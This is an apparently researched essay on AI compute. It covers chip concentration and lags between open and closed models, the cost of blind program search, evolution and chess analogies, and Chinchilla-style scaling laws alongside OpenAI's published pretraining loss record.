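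Moonshot's result is the most surprising for anyone who thinks compute decides everything. Raschka measured how far behind an open-weight model is by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. Developers may have had unreleased models with these scores earlier, so the true gaps could be longer.

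Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figures are probably closer to the truth, because developers can train on public tests or similar material.

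Even ten months is short considering how few chips China has. The 5% owned by Chinese companies comes to about a million H100e, less than OpenAI alone was using, and Moonshot is one of many companies sharing it. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

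A three-month lag amounts to a fairly small gap in compute. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier, effective compute at the frontier grows roughly 1.8-fold in 93 days. If scores depended only on effective compute, Kimi's score would be about what you would expect from a developer with a little over half as much as the leaders. Moonshot has not published how many chips it has, but it is very unlikely to have half as many as OpenAI.

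### Other explanations for the results

Chinese companies have had help that does not appear in the ownership figures. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers used to train their own. Training on a stronger model's answers takes much less computation than learning to produce them independently. If Moonshot trained Kimi this way, part of the computation behind Kimi took place in its rivals' data centres. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to close off all three kinds of help at once, so if the Chinese lag now grows, it will be hard to tell which kind mattered most.

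Not knowing how companies divide their chips internally also makes it hard to compare American companies. Epoch AI has estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta, but none for Amazon's or Microsoft's. Ergo may be weaker than Claude because Amazon's lab got few chips, started late, or chose worse methods, and it is impossible to tell which from the models' scores.

Talent is just as hard to separate from compute. When Meta decided in 2025 that it had to catch up, it promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". It also offered researchers very high pay and spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Meta evidently did not think chips would be enough. Companies with the best researchers also find it easier to raise money for chips, so the two advantages tend to go together.

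This comparison can't measure how much compute matters, because there are so few companies and they differ in so many ways. It is evidence against the idea that the company with the biggest fleet wins, since Google has the biggest and has had no clear lead. But the evidence that a small fleet is enough is weaker than Kimi's scores suggest, because Moonshot has been following others and no company with a small fleet has held the lead. The developers of the best models each had around a million H100e or more.

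### Why the frontier cannot outgrow the world for long

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's grew almost sixfold in 2025 alone. The world's total tripled that year, so both companies held a growing share of it.

AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows only while there are chips left to acquire. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, which would give them around 80% within five years. Epoch AI has since reported slower growth in the world's capacity, which brings the limit closer. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, with the other assumptions unchanged, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world after about three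 and a half years.

After that, frontier developers' compute could grow only as fast as the industry builds data centres. The industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *AI data centers* page that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep the frontier growing fourfold a year, annual spending would have to more than double each year, even allowing for cheaper and better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise compute growth at the frontier must slow, though developers would still get more chips each year and could still train better models with the ones they had.

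## How much computation a blind search for intelligence would need

Theorists have proved that searching through all possible programs works, given enough time. But the time needed doubles with each extra bit in the length of the program being sought. At recent rates, a year's growth in the world's AI chips would let a search reach programs only one or two bits longer in the same time. A slowdown in chip production would therefore hardly affect a company looking for AGI by blind search, though it would matter a great deal to one that trains ever larger models.

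### Running every program at once

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method, now known as universal search or Levin search, for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Universal search works without any knowledge of how to solve the problem. A program is a string of ones and zeros, so a computer can list every possible program. Universal search runs these programs side by side and checks their outputs until it finds a correct solution.

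The programs do not get equal time. One that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^−l of the total, so each extra bit halves its share. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple variant that runs the first program on the list at every second step, the second program at every second step of those left over, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. If some program of l bits would find a solution and check it in t steps, universal search will find one within about

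2^l × t steps.

The factor 2^l, where l is the program's length in bits, doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in one theoretical sense universal search is as fast as the best possible method. But for a 100-bit program, the factor is about 10^30.

Hutter found a way to cut this factor to 5. His algorithm looks for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, and spends most of its time running the fastest program it has proved correct so far. The exponential growth moves to the proof search, which adds a fixed amount of computation that doubles with every bit of the proof's length. Hutter also warns that his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. General intelligence is such a problem, since nobody has written a formal specification of it.

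### Searching for an agent

AIXI, the idealized agent described earlier, is a kind of specification. But *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm, because a computer can only get closer to AIXI's choices and can never be sure it has reached them.

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. He sets it out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* under the name AIXItl, where l is a limit on the length of each program and t a limit on how long it may take to choose an action. Every candidate program proposes an action and states how much reward it expects to earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest stated reward. A program could win every time by promising a fortune, so AIXItl admits only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they never overrate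 themselves. Hutter's nine steps come down to these:

1. Write out every possible string up to a chosen proof length, and keep the ones that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Give a rating of zero to any program that fails to answer within t steps.
4. Run all the remaining programs on everything the agent has observed so far.
5. Take the action with the highest rating, observe what happens, collect any reward and go back to step 4.

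There are about 2^l programs to run, so each action takes about t × 2^l steps. The first stage takes far more, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. If the proofs needed 1,000 bits, checking all the candidate proofs would take roughly 10^307 steps before the agent took its first action.

Hutter shows that AIXItl, judged by these proven ratings, does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. It may do worse than a program that acts well but whose choices cannot be justified in this form.

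Both methods need a way to score the candidates. Levin's needs a quick way to check answers, and AIXItl needs an environment that rewards the right behaviour. Even if researchers could agree on a test for general intelligence, it would have to require so little computation that it could be run an astronomical number of times. If the test had a loophole, the search would probably find a short program that exploited it long before it reached a long program that was actually intelligent.

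### A year on every AI chip in the world

The estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the number at 20.2 million on March 31, 2026. Each can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice the rate assumed earlier for training, which uses more precise numbers. If all of them ran at full speed for a year, the total would be

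20.2 million × 2 × 10^15 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 operations.

This is almost exactly 2^100, the number of different 100-bit programs, so the world's AI chips could perform one operation for each program. One hundred bits can hold about twelve characters of ordinary text.

One operation is not enough to run a program, let alone find out whether it is intelligent. The table shows two more realistic tests. The first gives each candidate program an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's estimate of the human brain's computing speed. The second gives it a whole childhood, as in Cotra's lifetime anchor, because a program that learns as children do would know nothing at the start.

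| Computation per candidate | Candidates tested in a year | Program length covered |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 bits |
| One hour at the brain's speed (3.6 × 10^18) | 350 billion | 38 bits |
| A human upbringing (10^24) | 1.3 million | 20 bits |

Twenty bits is less than three characters. Adding chips barely increases the length of the programs a search can cover. With 50 million H100-equivalents, a year-long search that spent one operation on each program would cover programs of 101.3 bits instead of 100, and 2.6-fold annual growth in computing capacity adds only 1.4 bits a year.

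Even a very compact program for training a small neural network takes several hundred characters, or thousands of bits. A different programming language could make it much shorter by giving short names to operations that are useful in machine learning. But choosing those operations requires knowing something about which programs are likely to work. Knowing 100 bits of the program in advance would help a blind search as much as multiplying the world's computing power by 10^30.

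### Evolution as a search that succeeded

Evolution produced intelligence without a plan and with far fewer than 2^1000 attempts. This was possible because natural selection kept what worked and varied it, rather than trying each design independently, so small improvements could build up.

Cotra's "evolution anchor" estimates how much computation this took. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes her reasoning. She assumed that the average ancestor, over the whole history of animals with neurons, did about as much computation as a nematode worm, and that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. Over roughly a billion years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, the total is

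10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

The AI chips running in March 2026 would need about 80 billion years to do this much arithmetic, nearly six times the age of the universe. They would need 25 seconds to do the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing. Cotra allowed that better algorithms could cut the evolutionary figure by a factor of up to 100,000, but the search would still take about 800,000 years.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, made a separate estimate by counting neurons instead of ancestors. If there are 10^19 insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons in total, which Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to cover other animals. They estimated that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending mainly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. (The inputs they list seem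 to give 10^34 at the low end.) The world's AI chips can now together perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is four million times as fast as the best supercomputer of 2012, though at lower precision, but the bottom of the range is still 250 million times higher.

Engineers would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Most natural selection was not for intelligence, and much of it was for things like immune defenses against parasites and parasites' ways around them. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. Engineers could test a candidate without simulating its entire life, and could make the tests gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought no one knew whether such improvements would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These reductions would shorten Cotra's figure of 80 billion years to 800,000 years, eight years, or less than a millionth of a second. With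 a range this wide, no one can predict when the search would become feasible. The reductions also depend on knowing what to select for and how to test for it, so the search becomes less blind as engineers achieve more of them.

Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP counts only what happens inside nervous systems, but a computer would also have to simulate the environment. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* therefore objects to treating the total as an upper bound. It points out that storing text or running an Atari game takes little computation, whereas simulating the kind of world in which animals evolved would take a great deal. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* also lists the computation needed to simulate an environment among its reasons for adjusting the figure.

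Shulman and Bostrom agreed that simulating a physically exact world would take far too much computation, but doubted that anyone would need to. An artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning might well produce intelligence faster than a copy of nature would. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need for simulation, but the robots would have to operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

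### Whether evolution was lucky

So far the estimates have assumed that one run of evolution on a planet like Earth is enough. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the success on Earth is weak evidence for this. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone asking how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. If the odds were that low, a computer might have to repeat the 10^41 FLOP computation about 10^1000 times.

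How much we can infer from our own existence about the computation a blind search would need depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you are one of the people created. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that actually exists. Everyone in that group finds that they exist whichever way the coin lands, so you should consider heads and tails equally likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads.

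The Self-Indication Assumption almost removes the worry that intelligence evolved by luck. If you began by thinking it equally likely that intelligence evolves easily or only by rare luck, you should now favor easy evolution by odds of around 10^1000 to one, because far more people like you would exist in that case. Shulman and Bostrom note that one might object to drawing such a strong factual conclusion from almost no evidence. The assumption also implies that if you give any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain of it.

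Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, so clever animals in other lineages are evidence of how much luck its evolution required. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever separately too. It therefore seems unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal took extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could have been a fluke. The final step to human intelligence, which no other living species has taken, could also have been one.

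The timing of evolution on Earth is also evidence of how many hard steps intelligence required. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, which suggests that there were few hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The model also implies that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

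If evolution was lucky, much of the luck may have come early, in steps such as the origin of life that engineers can skip. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that observer selection weakens the argument from evolution without destroying it. They were more pessimistic about computing power, and doubted that anyone could reduce the amount needed enough to make artificial evolution work.

### How chess programs search

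Chess has a perfect test of success, which general intelligence lacks, because the rules determine who has won. Searching the whole game is still impossible. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) distinguished programs that examine every line of play from those that select promising ones. Shannon estimated that a move by White and a reply by Black allow about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves allows about 10^120 (recounted in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu, 2025). He said that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, but at that rate, 10^120 variations would take about 10^106 years. Today's AI chips could reduce the time to around 10^90 years if each operation checked a whole variation.

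Many of these variations pass through the same positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, chess has about 10^47 positions. Looking at each once would still occupy the world's AI chips for nearly 10^17 years.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used far less computation. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. In that time it could search every option about 12 half-moves ahead. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 5 × 10^17 lines of this length, but Deep Blue could skip most of them without affecting its choice, because once it had found a reply that refuted a move, it did not need to look at the other replies.

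Deep Blue's builders deliberately made its search uneven. They gave up about two half-moves of general depth so that it could follow forcing sequences, such as checks and threats, much further than other lines. At the end of each line, special circuits scored the position using more than 8,000 features, including king safety and pawn structure. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips. But it considered the search itself good enough and spent most of its time improving the scoring, with help from a grandmaster.

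DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced this hand-written knowledge with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still played better. It did far more arithmetic on each position to judge which ones were worth exploring, so it may not have used less computation overall. The same design also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi.

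Genewein and colleagues are therefore right that naive search fails even at chess, as long as "naive" means without such guidance. Hutter could prove that an early version of his own agent outplayed any brute-force chess program of a certain speed, but he called the result practically useless because such programs play very badly.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" recommends

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) in support of brute force. Michael Nielsen, for example, summarises the essay as saying that methods using "brute force computation" keep beating those that rely on expert knowledge. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, uses the words "brute force" only once, when he reports the complaints of chess researchers whose methods had lost to Deep Blue.

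Sutton claims that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed and compensate by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a method that can use much more computation does better. Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech recognition, where statistical methods outperformed programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision, where neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges or simple shapes.

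Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that can absorb computation without limit. He thinks researchers should still build in "meta-methods", which are ways of finding good approximations, and leave the machine to discover the details of the world. Someone has to invent these meta-methods. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. He compares ways of doing research and predicts which will win as computers get cheaper. He does not say that the search should be blind, or that today's methods would produce AGI with enough computation.

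Deep Blue is a weaker example of the lesson than Sutton suggests, because people put a lot of work into tuning its 8,000 features. He is right that it relied on deep search much more than its rivals did, but its success does not show that chess knowledge was unimportant. AlphaZero is a better example, because its designers supplied the rules and the learning method, and the program learned how to play well by itself.

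Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why learning might succeed where blind search fails. They suggest that a large network trained to predict a huge range of data can be seen as a limited approximation to the ideal predictor inside AIXI. The network does most of the computation once, during training, and stores the results in its parameters, so it doesn't have to try every program each time it makes a prediction. They regard this as some support for taking current methods further, but not as proof that these methods will reach AGI.

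### Olympiad geometry on a laptop

Knowledge of a problem can still save an enormous amount of computation. In January 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A language model trained on 100 million computer-generated proofs suggested extra points and lines to draw, and another program applied rules of geometry. In DeepMind's tests, Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, solved ten of the problems.

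Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. The method translates a problem's assumptions and conclusion into polynomial equations, then uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. This time it solved 15 of the 30 problems, even though the software could not express four of them. They then combined it with two other classical techniques, one that applies a fixed list of geometric rules until nothing new follows and one that works out angles, ratios and distances. The three together solved 21 problems on an ordinary laptop, with a five-minute limit for each, slightly fewer than the 22.9 that the average silver medallist would have solved.

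None of these results came from blind search. On the laptop, Wu's method solved 14 of its 15 problems within five seconds because a mathematician had found a procedure that avoids most of the search. It also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, so together the two systems solved 27, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 25.9.

The general methods soon caught up. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry's successor solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. Later in 2025, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the whole competition, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Wu's method can only handle problems that can be turned into algebraic equations, while these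 models could also attempt the competition's other problems.

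## What more training computation buys

When developers put more compute into training a neural network, its predictions improve steadily, and researchers can estimate the improvement in advance. Blind search doesn't improve in this steady, predictable way. But it is much harder to forecast what the improved network will be able to do. And when a company's models suddenly improve, outsiders usually can't tell how much of the improvement came from compute.

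### The scaling hypothesis

The boldest claim for training compute is the "scaling hypothesis", which Gwern Branwen set out in 2020 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, intelligence comes from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience on a large enough scale. Nobody would have to design planning or reasoning into the network, because a big enough network would develop whatever it needed.

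Gwern explains how learning to predict text could lead to general abilities. A network can predict the same text in several ways. Suppose the training data contains many sums. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of answers in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so at first memorising is easier. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and a network wouldn't have room to memorise them all. After enough examples, the most compact way to predict the answers is to add the numbers.

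Gwern thinks the same pressure gave GPT-3 the ability to learn new tasks from examples in its prompt. Its training text contained countless procedures that differed slightly from one another, and learning each separately would have taken more of the model's capacity than learning how to learn them. GPT-2, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, was apparently too small or had too little training to develop this ability.

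This explanation came after the fact. Gwern was surprised by what GPT-3 could do, and acknowledged that researchers were still debating why large networks generalise so well. The argument also doesn't show which abilities will appear at which size. Training puts little pressure on a network of any size to develop an ability that hardly helps it predict the training text.

### How loss falls with size and data

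The scaling hypothesis became easier to take seriously because the improvement in prediction followed simple formulas. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes how to measure how well a model predicts. You take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, then average the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Always giving the correct token a probability of 25% would produce a loss of 1.39, and always giving it 50% would produce a loss of 0.69.

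In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law as models, datasets and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. They recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much data.

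In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion. After training more than 400 models, they found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, roughly threefold each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on a wide range of tests, using about as much compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much data. The same amount of compute could therefore produce a noticeably better or worse model, depending on how people chose to divide it between model size and data.

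Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss on unseen text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Their sum is the "reducible" loss.

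In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula.

| Estimate | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

DeepMind's constants fitted the recovered data badly. They also conflicted with the results of two other methods in DeepMind's paper, whereas the new constants agreed with those results. DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify the narrow margins of error it reported. It had probably made fewer than 500.

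Later work traced the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind to details of the experiments. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song showed in 2024 that much of it came from how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI had left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model, and most of OpenAI's models were small. The same year, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result and corrected its set-up one step at a time. They counted the computation in the last layer, shortened the warm-up period at the start of training, and tuned the training settings separately for each model size. With all three corrections, their result closely matched DeepMind's recommendation.

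### What ten times the compute removes

The formula becomes a statement about compute once you know what training costs. Each parameter needs about six arithmetic operations for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the network, so the total compute is roughly C = 6ND. If a developer always picks the best combination of N and D, the reducible loss shrinks in proportion to

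C^(−ab/(a + b)) = C^(−0.178)

with Epoch AI's constants. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.178), or about 0.66.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 |

The first tenfold increase in training compute removes 34% of the reducible loss. The second takes ten times as much compute and removes 34% of what is left, which is 22% of the original amount. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. With DeepMind's original constants, each tenfold increase removes 30% instead of 34%.

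A small fall in loss, from 1.960 to 1.912, means that the model gives the correct next token about 5% more probability on average. These gains multiply over a passage, so the larger model assigns a typical 100-token paragraph about 120 times the probability that the smaller one does.

At the recent growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, the largest training runs take about 1.8 years to grow tenfold. The formula predicts that scaling a fixed method at this rate will keep reducing the loss, but by less each year. This prediction holds only if developers can find three times as much good text for each tenfold increase in compute, which may not be possible for much longer.

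### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

For several years, outsiders did not know whether the largest commercial models were still following curves like these. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' losses going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that the best way to follow progress in AI is to measure how well models compress data, which is equivalent to predicting it. He thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that models gain from being trained to predict data.

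OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. On average (by geometric mean), GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the third model 47%.

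The loss did not fall steadily between these points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest chat model at the time of its release in February 2025. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, it fell to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

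METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models, leaving out the unreleased one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for this factor is roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

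If compute had grown steadily and the method had stayed the same, the falls would have become smaller each year, the opposite of what happened. Something must have changed, possibly only the rate at which OpenAI's training runs were growing.

How much more compute OpenAI would have needed to cut the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with its old methods depends on the lowest loss anyone could achieve on this code, which is E in the formula. If the exponent of 0.178 applies, OpenAI would have needed 13 times as much compute with a floor of 0.5, or about 125 times as much with a floor of 0.65. The chart is consistent with both floors.

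GPT-4.5 gives a reason to doubt that the exponent applies. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote when the model came out that each half-step in GPT's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. If so, the formula implies that the fall in loss from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.876 for GPT-4.5 removed 34% of the reducible loss, which would put the floor at about 0.81. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already well below that. Either GPT-4.5 gained less from its compute than the formula implies, or loss on this code falls more slowly with compute than loss on ordinary text. The second explanation would not be surprising, since the constants come from a different dataset and from methods that are now years old.

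### What a lower loss is worth

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its usefulness, and GPT-4.5 shows how far the two can diverge. 机器之心 reported the scores in this table, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
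| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so more pretraining produced a more capable model. But o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, gained more over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

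Loss doesn't capture this kind of improvement, because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning starts. This matters for policy as well as forecasting. Pachocki had suggested that developers agree on limits for loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wrote that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

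Pretraining still matters for models like o3 because reinforcement learning needs a starting point. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge that later training helps the model use.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of the progress would continue if loss stopped falling. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusting for differences in how they divide text into tokens. He then used this loss and the finished model's release date to predict its ECI score, which accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%, with a 95% interval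 of 35% to 75%) would have happened at a fixed loss.

Loss is therefore a good indicator of ability at any one time, but each year's models are more capable than the previous year's at the same loss. Ivanov was unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models. The result may also not hold if developers could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into other methods.

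Improvements in loss and ability have not even sped up at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently beginning with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. On those three, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. All three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because computers can easily check answers. Meanwhile, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed.

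In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but according to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. Three METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, and both indices allow them to use many. Improvements in this skill could have raised scores during the years when loss was flat. If those improvements then slowed just as pretraining progress sped up, overall ability could have kept rising at about the same rate.

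No formula yet predicts a model's abilities from its loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI measured its models on code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code, so they might have improved more at predicting code than other text. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation, but points out that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

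Ivanov's data is some evidence against Ord's explanation. He measured loss separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and his main result was about the same whichever he used. But none of his 19 models came from OpenAI's closed series, and OpenAI could have changed its mix of training data more sharply than other developers.

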